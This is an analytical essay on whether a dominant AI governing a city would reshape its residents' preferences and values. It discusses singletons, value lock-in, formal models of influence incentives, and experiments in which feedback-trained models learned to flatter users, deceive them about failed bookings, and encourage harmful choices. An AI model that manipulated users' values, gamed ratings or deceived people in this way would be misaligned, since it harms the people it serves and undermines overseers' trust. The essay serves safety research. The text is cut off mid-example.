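# Would a dominant AI system change what the people it governs want?

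## The question and the terms it needs

Whether an AI that governed people would also change what they want is a question that involves both AI safety and political philosophy. Most of the question arises in an imaginary city where a single AI system runs the news feeds, the schools, the search engine and every resident's personal assistant. The system also governs the city. It sets taxes, grants permits and directs the police, and nobody can switch it off or vote it out. A girl who starts school there this year will learn to read from it, ask it about her first job, and get its account of every political dispute. What will she and her neighbours want in thirty years, and would they have wanted the same things without the system?

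The second half of that question matters because people's wants change even without an AI system. In 1972, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the main US social survey dropped the question, according to *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020). So in the city, we look for a departure from the baseline, which is the course people's preferences would have taken without the system.

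Parts of such a city are already being built. Abu Dhabi plans to have what it calls the world's first AI-native government by the end of 2027, with OpenAI's models in a central role, according to The National's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026). Its public-services platform has 3.8 million users and handles 95% of requests with AI, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). Infobae's *Estudiantes del sector público salvadoreño tendrán tutor gratuito con IA* (2026) reports that El Salvador's government has agreed with Elon Musk's xAI to give more than a million public-school pupils its model Grok as a tutor. But people remain in charge in both places. Teachers still lead the Salvadoran classrooms, and an Abu Dhabi official told The National that judgment and decisions stay with humans. Both governments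 also chose their supplier and could presumably drop it.

### What "dominant" means

A dominant AI system is one with effective control over a society and no rival able to remove it. It is a special case of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Under this definition, the agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

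Under this definition, even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, so a city with neighbours is clearly not one. The city is a scaled-down model whose residents have more recourse than people under a singleton would, because they can leave or look at how people live elsewhere. Bostrom counts the loss of such outside correctives among the dangers of a bad singleton, and thinks surveillance and mind-control technology might make a bad singleton permanent.

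A singleton can be good, bad or neutral. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Such a machine might even be "virtually undetectable" in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security while people pursued their own very different projects. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would micromanage or try to expand its powers.

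The definition includes control over taxes and territory but not over what people want, which leaves the question about the city open. Someone could accept that a dominant AI system will exist one day and still expect it to leave the girl's values alone, so the claim that it would reshape them needs a separate argument.

### Beliefs, preferences and core values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a person's comparative evaluation of options, which ranks one above another. Many preferences depend on beliefs about what the options will bring. In the encyclopedia's example, a person prefers toothpaste with fluoride because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and if she stops believing it she may well stop preferring it. Other preferences change because the person's basic evaluations have changed, with no new fact involved.

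Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, illustrate the difference with someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead her to believe that the land is degraded scrub when it in fact holds endangered species. This changes her belief, and perhaps her preference about the development, but not her concern for living species. Alternatively, the assistant might leave her factual beliefs alone and press her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. If she keeps that view, the assistant has changed a core value, something she cares about for its own sake and that new facts alone need not alter. Sharma and colleagues reserve the word "values" for principles of this kind, which guide a person across many situations.

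Some invented numbers help here. Say the resident puts the benefit of the new jobs at 5, the loss of a living forest at 20, and the probability that the land really is living forest at *p*. Counting the land left as it is as zero, clearing it is worth

$$5 - 20p$$

to her. With *p* at 0.6 the result is −7, and she opposes the development. There are two ways to turn her round:

- Persuade her that the land is probably scrub. With *p* at 0.1, clearing is worth 3, and she supports it.
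- Leave *p* at 0.6 and wear down the weight she gives the forest from 20 to 4. Clearing is now worth 2.6, and she supports it.

She votes the same way in both cases. But when somebody walks her through the forest and *p* goes to 1, the misinformed resident goes back to strongly opposing the development (−15), while the resident whose values have changed still wants the trees gone (+1).

Somebody has to take her there for that test to work. A system with full information control, meaning control over what people can see, hear and say, could keep *p* at 0.1 for the rest of her life, so a preference that rests on a false belief might last as long as a changed value would. The distinction still matters, because learning the facts could reverse that preference but might not reverse a changed value.

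Not everyone accepts that the deeper kind of change happens. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing are all compatible with fixed underlying preferences, and that only information, prices and incomes change. If they are right, a dominant AI system could mislead the girl and change what things cost her, but not what she fundamentally cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on their view, partly because people remember their tastes changing as they grew up, in ways that new information does not seem to explain.

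### Obedience and pretence

Suppose the city fines anyone who protests against the development, and the protests stop. People's behaviour has changed, but what they want may not have. In *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Samuel Bowles (1998) distinguishes the two in a way that can be tested. He argues that an institution's incentives and constraints can change behaviour without changing preferences, whereas changed preferences go on explaining what people do in settings quite unlike the one that produced them. If a resident who stayed silent moves to a town with no fines and joins the first campaign to save a wood, the fines had changed her behaviour but not her preferences.

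She might also go beyond silence and tell everyone she is in favour. Timur Kuran, another economist, calls this preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes a definition in which a person falsifies a preference by choosing a public one that differs from her private preference, meaning what she would express without social pressure. Researchers have studied this under real regimes, where it makes reported opinion hard to trust.

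Sharma and colleagues add a case without pressure. The resident knows the facts and cares about the forest, but she is short of time and asks an assistant to draft her public comment, and the draft misstates her position. She has not changed her mind or lied, yet the record lists her as a supporter. An official counting comments cannot tell her from residents who were misled, frightened or truly converted.

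One category can also turn into another over time. Kuran writes in *Private Truths, Public Lies* that arrangements resting on falsified preferences may gradually gain genuine acceptance if they last long enough. Bowles describes a mechanism that could produce this change, taken from the psychologist Leon Festinger. A factory worker who becomes a foreman has to give orders, which conflicts with the opinions he formed on the shop floor, and he soon adopts the opinions of a foreman. Someone who finds only obedience in the city after five years therefore can't conclude much about what they would find after thirty.

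### Stable preferences and endogenous preferences

Preferences are stable, in the sense that matters here, if they return to their old position after an outside push. Kiley and Vaisey, who are sociologists, write the idea down as one of two rival models of how a person answers the same survey question year after year. Let *y* be the answer that person *i* gives in year *t*, and let *v* stand for whatever influences that year brings. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the last one:

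$$y_{i,t} = y_{i,t-1} + v_{i,t}$$

In the settled dispositions model, each answer starts from a fixed personal tendency *U*:

$$y_{i,t} = U_i + v_{i,t}$$

Suppose a resident rates protecting forests at 8 out of 10, and a year of hostile coverage pushes her answer down to 6. Under active updating, 6 is her new starting point, while under settled dispositions she drifts back to 8 after the coverage ends. But the settled model assumes that the pushes on a person average out to zero over time. They would not in a city whose only news source pushes the same way every year, and her answers could stay near 6 for decades without any change in her underlying tendency.

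Endogenous preferences are preferences that people's institutions, markets and culture partly produce. The opposite assumption, that preferences form independently of these influences, has a long history in economics. Bowles traces it to Thomas Hobbes, who asked readers to consider men as if they had sprung from the earth like mushrooms. According to Bowles, people pick up most preferences as they pick up an accent, often without anyone intending it.

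People get their accents entirely from others, yet most adults would find theirs very hard to lose. A preference can likewise be both endogenous and stable, because "endogenous" describes where it came from and "stable" describes how it responds to pressure. In the settled dispositions model, a preference is normally both, because early socialisation fixes the tendency *U*.

This makes age important in the city. A man who was fifty when the system took over already has settled tendencies, and the system may never change them much. A girl who started school that year forms hers under the system. If they are just as stable as his, they will still preserve what the system taught her thirty years later, when he is eighty and she is running the city.

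### The claim in four steps

The claim that a dominant AI system would change what people want combines four claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

1. **The system has a reason to change preferences.** "Reason" implies no malice here, or even a wish. It means that the system does better on whatever objective it pursues if people come to want different things. A machine that only kept the peace might have no such reason.
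2. **It has the means.** Control over what people see, hear and say has to be enough to move their preferences, and for the strongest version of the claim their core values. Changing what they believe or how they behave would fall short of that.
3. **The changes feed back into the system.** If the system learns from people's views, and those views are partly its own work, then each round of learning starts from opinions that it has already shifted. This is a feedback loop, and it fails to form if the system's objective is fixed or if it learns from something it does not influence.
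4. **The result lasts.** The new preferences have to survive after the push weakens, and pass to people who were born later. The extreme case is lock-in, where one set of values has become dominant and is very hard to reverse.

Some of the steps matter more than others. The claim fails if the system has no means of changing what people want. If it has the means but no reason to use them, it might still change people by accident. A system with a fixed objective could also remake a society's values without feedback, though feedback may well make the result harder to undo. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which models populations of people and AI systems, finds that lock-in becomes a larger risk once the interaction between them shapes the population's norms.

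Two counterarguments deserve serious consideration. One is that people's values, once formed, are too stable for anyone who controls information to remake. The other is that society has always made people's preferences, so an AI system doing the same would be nothing new. These arguments are in tension, because the second depends on much of the outside influence that the first rules out. But there could be a good deal of truth in both, since values can come from society and still be hard to change once formed.

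No dominant AI system exists, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from formal models, from states that came close to monopolising information, and from experiments with today's AI systems. In one experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral judgments, and the shift lasted at least 14 days. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as a neutral one, which suggests that most did not notice the attempt. The experiment is evidence that an AI can shift people's moral judgments, but not that a dominant AI would have reason to, because the experimenters decided what the chatbot should argue for. A two-week follow-up also can't show what would happen over thirty years. Research on the longer process is thin. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues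 that most work on AI and human values is about which values a system should serve, and neglects how people form and revise their values while living with one.

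## Why a system in control would change preferences, or leave them alone

Suppose the system that runs the imaginary city has built a tram line that two thirds of the residents dislike. It could move the line, or it could leave it in place and use a year of news stories, school projects and chats with personal assistants to make people like trams more. Its choice depends on its objective, and in particular on whether people's opinions count towards that objective.

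### Deliberate reasons

One reason for the system to change people's opinions is security. Residents who approve of the government are less likely to sabotage the power supply or hide weapons for people who would, so the system could watch them less. Because changing preferences is only a means to security here, the system could stop if it found an easier way to stay safe.

For some systems, though, what people think would be part of the goal. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss institutions that run on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. One goal they think such an institution could preserve far into the future is reverence for a particular religion. Police can force people to attend worship, but if the goal is sincere reverence, the system has to change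 what people believe. Another goal on their list, a ban on weapons of mass destruction, can be enforced even if everybody resents it, so it doesn't require changing anyone's beliefs.

A dominant system might also change people's preferences for somebody else's profit or power. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalised assistant gradually shifts its users' wishes in commercially or politically valuable directions while seeming only to serve them. This is a warning, not an experimental finding, but wanting profit or power is common, and whoever builds a dominant system could design it to pursue them.

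Finally, a system could try to change people for their own good. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her the next time she is tired. Plenty of people would pay for such a trainer, although it overrides what Diana wants at the moment it acts.

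A benevolent system in charge of a city would find many things to correct in its residents besides poor fitness, such as prejudice, impatience and bad diets, and the residents couldn't opt out. Benevolence may well be a more dependable reason for changing people than malice or indifference, because a system that cares only about staying in power doesn't need the people it governs to become better.

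### Could a powerful system just ignore what people want?

A system with enough power may not need anybody's approval, which weakens the security reason for changing what people want. Human rulers need approval partly because the soldiers, police and officials who carry out their orders can refuse. Forethought divides the internal rebellions that have brought down states into those that essential supporters launched or allowed and those that succeeded even though these supporters opposed them throughout. If loyal AI does the work of the army and the administration, no human supporters are left to defect, and a rebellion of the second kind would have to defeat a far stronger opponent by force. Dictators' efforts to win public approval are therefore poor evidence that a dominant AI system would do the same.

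Watching people would also be affordable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme arrangement in which a separate loyal AI watches each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight high-end graphics processors, which they think probably have at least as much computing power as a human brain. That comes to $87,600 per resident per year, which no city could pay. But they cite historical falls in the price of computation of between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At the slowest rate, the annual bill per resident would fall to about $400 after three decades, and at the fastest, to under $300 after one. They also expect a society with this kind of AI to be much richer.

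They doubt that a dominant institution would have to go that far. It would need to control access to powerful weapons and to stop people from escaping its reach, for instance by settling in space. As for controlling ideas, they see "little or no reason" for it if the AI systems that keep the institution running are loyal, with two partial exceptions:

- Some AI systems might stay loyal only if they never meet certain arguments. The institution would then have to keep those arguments from becoming common. The three think this unlikely.
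- Some technology, such as a superior form of AI, might threaten the institution, which would then have to hold back technical development.

Both exceptions are reasons to suppress knowledge. Neither requires the girl in the city to grow up with different core values, although never hearing certain arguments as a child might change her values.

I think a system that could watch everyone would save few resources by also making people more contented. A defender of the security motive could argue that the system might do so anyway to reduce the surveillance it needs, since a system that already writes the news could influence people with almost no extra effort. But surveillance is meant to catch the rare person who tries to build a weapon. A campaign that wins over 99% of a million residents leaves 10,000 unconvinced, and the system would have to keep watching everybody to find out who they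 are.

A system still gaining dominance has a stronger motive to change people's preferences than one already in control, because it depends on human staff, voters and allies. It might change those preferences while it needs people's help and then have no reason to change them back.

The objection only addresses people as a threat to the system. It fails for any system whose goal refers to human approval or satisfaction, because unhappy residents directly lower that system's score, however secure it is. Power makes the problem worse, because a weak system has to please people as they are, while a powerful one can either improve the trams or change what passengers want. A well-meaning designer might write such a goal, for example "Keep the residents satisfied." The city might also keep its elections, since Forethought points out that a regime could be safe from revolution and still let people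 change it by voting. A system with any stake in the result would then have a reason to influence the voters.

### A model in which people can change

A system with an approval-based goal could change people without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues study how this happens by extending the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an AI system that acts step by step. At each step, the system picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over some number of steps *H*, called the horizon. In the standard model, the reward function, which determines the reward at each step, never changes.

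Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process lets it change:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

- *S* is the set of states the world can be in, such as where the tram line runs.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. Each one is a *θ*.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the system.
- *T* gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action.
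- *R* with the subscript *θ* is the reward function of a person in cognitive state *θ*.

The system's actions can change both the world and the person who judges it. A resident might give the same tram line 2 points today and 8 after a year of stories about trams.

A person's cognitive state, *θ*, includes anything that affects their judgment, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, so it covers more than core values. Misleading a resident about whether a forest is alive would change *θ*, and so would wearing down her concern for forests. A result in this model can therefore show that a system has a reason to change how people judge things, but not that it would target their core values.

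Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a baseline in which the system has always done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy makes the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would in that baseline. This definition includes side effects, so a system can have an influence incentive without aiming to influence people. They admit that "doing nothing" can be hard to define in practice. It would be especially hard to define for a government that already runs the schools, because closing them would influence children too.

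### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 in his natural state and +100 when he is a conspiracy theorist.

So the first act of influence scores −100 and each later one scores +100. After two steps the total is back to zero, and from the third step it is positive. Doing nothing earns something too. In the example of Diana and her trainer, which has the same mathematical structure, each step of inaction earns 10 points from the original self. With those numbers, influence at every step earns

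$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

and doing nothing earns 10*H*. At two steps that is 0 against 20, so the system leaves Bob alone. At three steps it is 100 against 30, and the best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. At ten steps it is 800 against 100.

This calculation lets Bob judge each step as the person he is at that step, which is only one way of keeping score. Carroll and colleagues call it real-time reward and compare it with final reward, where the person at the end judges every step, and initial reward, where the person at the start does:

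$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The formulas differ only in the subscript of *θ*, but over three steps that is enough to reverse the verdict on what to do with Bob:

| Objective | Who judges | Influence at every step | Do nothing |
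|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |

Final reward restricts the system least, because the total never counts Bob's original objection. Even with a single step, the system earns 100 for influencing Bob and 10 for doing nothing.

Someone might object that if Bob really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should grow with the number of years he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own number too, and so on without end. They also point out that adding the scores assumes that 100 points from one version of Bob are worth the same as 100 from another, which philosophers dispute. This is a good reason to doubt that converting Bob is right, but it doesn't protect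 him, because a system that maximises the total will convert him even if the total is meaningless.

### Existing systems that let the changed person judge

Real-time reward resembles what many recommender systems maximise. Such a system chooses the next video, the user watches or leaves, and the system counts the engagement. The user judges each video as she is at that moment, including any changes the earlier videos have made in her. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a fully deployed recommender that learns from its users' reactions. In a live test, training on those reactions raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a learned model of what users like. The report argues that user reactions directly reflect real preferences and so leave less room for the system to game its reward. That may be true if the alternative is an imperfect model of the user.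 But watch time can rise because the videos suit people better or because people come to want more of what the app offers, and the figures don't show which happened.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, is closer to final reward. People compare finished answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Because they judge after reading, anything that wins them over while they read counts in the answer's favour, including flattery, a confident tone and the omission of awkward facts.

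Carroll and colleagues illustrate the risk with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her health worries achieves this better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt, and she is truly satisfied. Anyone who surveyed her then would conclude that the assistant had served her well.

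### Holding people to what they wanted at the start

The obvious fix is to judge by the person's original preferences, as initial reward does. In the table this protects Bob, but only because he started out in his natural state. If he had been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, its best policy would be to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then lost interest by chance, it would do best to convert him back, against his present wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every so often might not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will still ask for conspiracy theories.

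Initial reward can also give a system a reason to keep people from finding out what else they might like. Carroll and colleagues show this with a cooking game in which a robot and a human work together, and the human comes to enjoy whichever task she does. At first she cares only about delivering finished plates. If she carries an onion to the pot, she will start to like carrying onions, which is a loss by her original standards. So the robot does best by blocking her way to the pot, even when the onion would have raised the team's score. Real-time reward gives the robot the opposite incentive. A dish takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves carrying onions can get more enjoyment, and the robot does well to block the plates until she carries onions instead and learns to love it.

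The girl in the city would be in much the same position. A system that held her to the wishes she had at six would have a reason to keep her away from anything that might give her new ones.

Initial reward doesn't reliably keep people as they are, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man named Derek who most wants to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. A life of poetry scores highly by his present standards, so the assistant does best to push him into it. Once he is a poet, he hates it and gives −10 to every step of his new life. The assistant still does best to keep him at it, because only his original judgment counts. The objective ignores changes in Derek's preferences, but it still leads the assistant to cause a large one, because becoming a poet changes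 what he wants.

The paper's five other objectives have faults of their own, which matter more for the question of which changes are legitimate.

### Why the length of the plan doesn't settle it

Bob was safe from a system that planned two steps ahead and lost to one that planned three. Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues generalises this. It covers cases with finitely many states and actions, no randomness and two cognitive states, where one particular action changes the person and nothing changes her back. Take the best long-run average reward per step that the system can earn without ever changing her, and compare it with an average it could earn once she has changed. Suppose that, for some positive number *ε*,

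$$\bar{r}_{\text{changed}} - \bar{r}_{\text{unchanged}} > \epsilon$$

Then, for every sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes her.

The proof works because changing a resident's preferences causes a fixed loss once, while the gain recurs at every step. Suppose she gives the city's services 6 points a day, the most the system can achieve with her current expectations, and would give them 7 if she expected less. Lowering her expectations annoys her, which subtracts 200 points once. A system that plans a month ahead leaves her alone, but one that plans a year ahead lowers her expectations, because it makes up the loss after 200 days and gains a point a day for the rest of the year.

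The theorem applies only if the system can turn the person into a version of herself who is easier to please. It also assumes that she can't change back. Bob changes back whenever the system stops, so strictly the theorem doesn't cover him, although the same arithmetic applies. Real people would probably need some upkeep too, and if the upkeep outweighs the daily gain, the incentive disappears. The stability of people's preferences therefore affects whether a system has a reason to change them, as well as whether it can.

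Making a system plan only a short way ahead is a simple way to remove some kinds of influence, but not those that are rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and reduces trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead always serves it, while one that plans further ahead can predict the loss. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also make slower kinds of influence worthwhile, such as getting users addicted, which a short-sighted system could never have discovered.

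No single planning horizon separates systems that would influence preferences from systems that wouldn't. In one constructed example, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but suboptimal from two to five, optimal from six to fifteen, and suboptimal again from sixteen. In another, it is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd. A system that governs a city couldn't use a short horizon anyway, because sewers and pensions need planning decades ahead.

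The short-sighted version of the problem affected real users in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's model GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025) quotes the company's view that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. According to the news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it had good ratings in live tests.

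OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible response to flattery, which people may tire of. But it also lengthens the system's horizon, and it would not rule out a case like Alice's, since she was satisfied in the long term.

### What models have learned from feedback

Before that episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested whether training on ratings teaches a model to manipulate. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, other language models played the users and gave ratings, and the researchers trained it on the ratings and repeated the cycle. No real person took part. They tried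 four settings:

- In therapy conversations, some users wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence. The model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of travelling.
- Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
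- Users asked political questions that gave away their views. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the view.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded it. The model learned to recognise those users and gave everyone else proper advice, so an average over all users would hardly have shown a problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often missed it.

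Safeguards only partly worked. Williams and colleagues mixed in safety data, up to three quarters of the training material, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. When the therapy model was made to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to a model's internal workings, but this suggests that a system could describe its influence as benevolent, and perhaps reason as if it were, when the ratings had produced it.

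Only the advice setting has the structure of Bob's case. There the model first moved an undecided person towards an action, then got better ratings because she enjoyed the result. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. In the other settings the model mostly flattered or deceived people, which needn't change what they want. Agreeing with someone's extreme political views, for example, leaves those views unchanged or hardens them. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When the researchers tried up to ten, the training became unstable and the harm didn't increase significantly. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that models learn to game ratings than that they learn to change what people want over time.

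A separate experiment with real users supports the same conclusion. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to messages. They tested three versions on the public, each on at least a million prompts. Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with a moderate weight on hearts than to the baseline, and 28% more to the version with a heavy weight. Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so even the larger gain is tiny in absolute terms.

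The heavily weighted version learned to say goodbye more often, because people tend to send a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of its replies that contained "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. None of this shows that anyone's preferences changed, and the behavior was clumsy, but the developers noticed it because they compared the new version with an old one and read the conversations. Somebody outside the city's system would need to check it in the same way.

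These cases suggest that an approval-seeking system might leave preferences alone because it could raise its score more easily in other ways. For example, telling a resident that her objection to the tram line is perceptive takes less work than making her like trams. But flattery doesn't fix the tram line, and she will keep seeing it. Such tricks should work worst when people live with the results for years and are repeatedly asked about them, as they would be in the city. A system that couldn't or wouldn't improve the results would then have more to gain from changing what people want.

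The later experiments cover more than small talk, including politics. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each time, twenty simulated people chose between two messages, and the training favoured the winner. Harmful content such as misrepresentation, disinformation and populist rhetoric increased in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, the share of campaign messages with disinformation rose from 5.7% to as much as 7.2%. There were exceptions, such as the other model's social media posts, which became more accurate.

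El and Zou tested one of these results on real people, who preferred the trained model's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. So what a model learns from simulated people can work on real ones, at least when they are choosing between two product descriptions. The pressure in this study came from competition, and a dominant system has no competitors. But it could still ask residents to compare two drafts of its announcement about the trams, and keep the one they preferred.

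## How control of information can change what people want

Suppose the city's system has a reason to make residents like the tram line but uses no fines or police. It can still influence what they believe about trams, which alternatives they know of, how often they hear the case for trams, what their neighbours seem to think, and who teaches them and keeps them company. Some of these influences can change only preferences that rest on beliefs, while others may change core values.

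### Beliefs, options and repetition

The most direct way to change what people want is to change their beliefs about consequences. A resident who opposes the line because she thinks it delays ambulances will probably drop her objection if she hears from every source that ambulances now arrive sooner. As in the forest example, this changes her belief but not her core values, so she could object again if she saw accurate ambulance records.

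The system doesn't have to falsify the records, because it can supply a misleading interpretation of true ones. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, give the example of an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to predict the sixth, and at first considers every success rate *θ* from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the same rate applies to all five start-ups, the sixth has a 57% chance of success. But a persuader can claim that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three count, which raises the prediction to 80%. In the example the first account is true, yet the false one makes the actual record more probable:

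$$\text{same rate throughout: } \int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\theta^3\,d\theta \approx 1.7\%$$

$$\text{new rate after two failures: } \int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\,d\theta \times \int_0^1 \theta^3\,d\theta \approx 8.3\%$$

An investor who picks the account that best fits the facts will therefore pick the false one. More data may not help her, because a longer record has more points at which things could have changed. Residents who remember two bad years of trams and three good ones could be misled in the same way.

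The system can also limit which options people know of. Suppose a resident would prefer night buses to trams and trams to driving, but has never heard of night buses. She will ask for trams. Her ranking hasn't changed, so hearing about the buses could be enough to change her request. Over many years, though, the ranking itself might change. In the cooking game of Carroll and colleagues, the human came to enjoy whichever task she did, and a resident who has only ever had trams might likewise grow fond of them. That would be an adaptive preference, one that people form by adjusting their wants to what is available, and hearing about the buses might then no longer change her request. But the cooking game assumes this kind of change, so it isn't evidence that people work that way.

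Repeated exposure affects beliefs when people count the same evidence more than once. Say a resident thinks there is a 50% chance that the trams are safe, then reads an inspection report that is twice as likely to appear if they are safe as if they are not. Her estimate should rise to 67%. If she then hears the report's finding from the radio, her assistant, a teacher and a neighbour, and treats all five sources as independent, her estimate rises to 97%. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) study this kind of error in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. It would be easy to make in a city where the radio, the assistant and the teacher all draw on one system.

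Repetition can also change what people like without changing their beliefs. People tend to like tunes and faces more simply because they have encountered them before, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. New facts wouldn't necessarily undo this liking. But getting used to the look of a tram is a much smaller change than ceasing to care about forests, so the mere-exposure effect alone is weak evidence that repetition would change core values.

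### Other people

The system could also influence people by making a view seem more popular than it is. Two thirds of the residents dislike the tram line, but the system could tell each of them that 80% of her neighbours like it. She might conclude that the neighbours know something she doesn't, which changes a belief, or she might pretend to agree, which is preference falsification. Neither response changes her core values at first. But if she praises the trams in public, her neighbours take her for a real supporter, and the false figure becomes a little more accurate. Kuran suggests that pretended acceptance can gradually become genuine, so apparent social approval might eventually change core values too.

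A person's companions and teachers can shape their values more directly. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) distinguishes three ways governments shape opinion: controlling information, rewarding compliance, and forming preferences directly through schooling. Schooling differs because children learn what to care about along with the facts, often before they have any view that a lesson could contradict. For example, a teacher who praises a girl for planting a tree teaches her to value doing so without making a prediction she could later find false. Schooling is therefore the most likely of these channels to affect core values, and states that controlled their schools offer the best evidence of how well it works.

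Among adults, talking with other people can weaken the influence of whoever controls the news. In a later paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam model people who exchange interpretations and adopt whichever one in their network best explains the facts, given what they already believed. In many kinds of network, these exchanges move people's beliefs back toward what they were before they saw the facts. Residents who discuss the trams over dinner might therefore undo part of a campaign's effect. But if many of them talk mostly to their assistants, the system takes part in the conversations that would otherwise have weakened its message.

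### Persuading someone who knows how you choose the evidence

A source with an obvious agenda can influence even a perfectly rational listener. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, so she gives each piece of evidence the weight it deserves, given how it was produced.

In the example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and both the judge and the prosecutor know it. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the judge knows his choices, and he must report the results honestly.

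Without an investigation, she acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

- All 30 guilty ones get a "guilty" result.
- Of the 70 innocent ones, 30 get a "guilty" result and 40 get an "innocent" result.

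When the judge sees a "guilty" result, Bayes's rule gives

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{"guilty" result}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = 0.5$$

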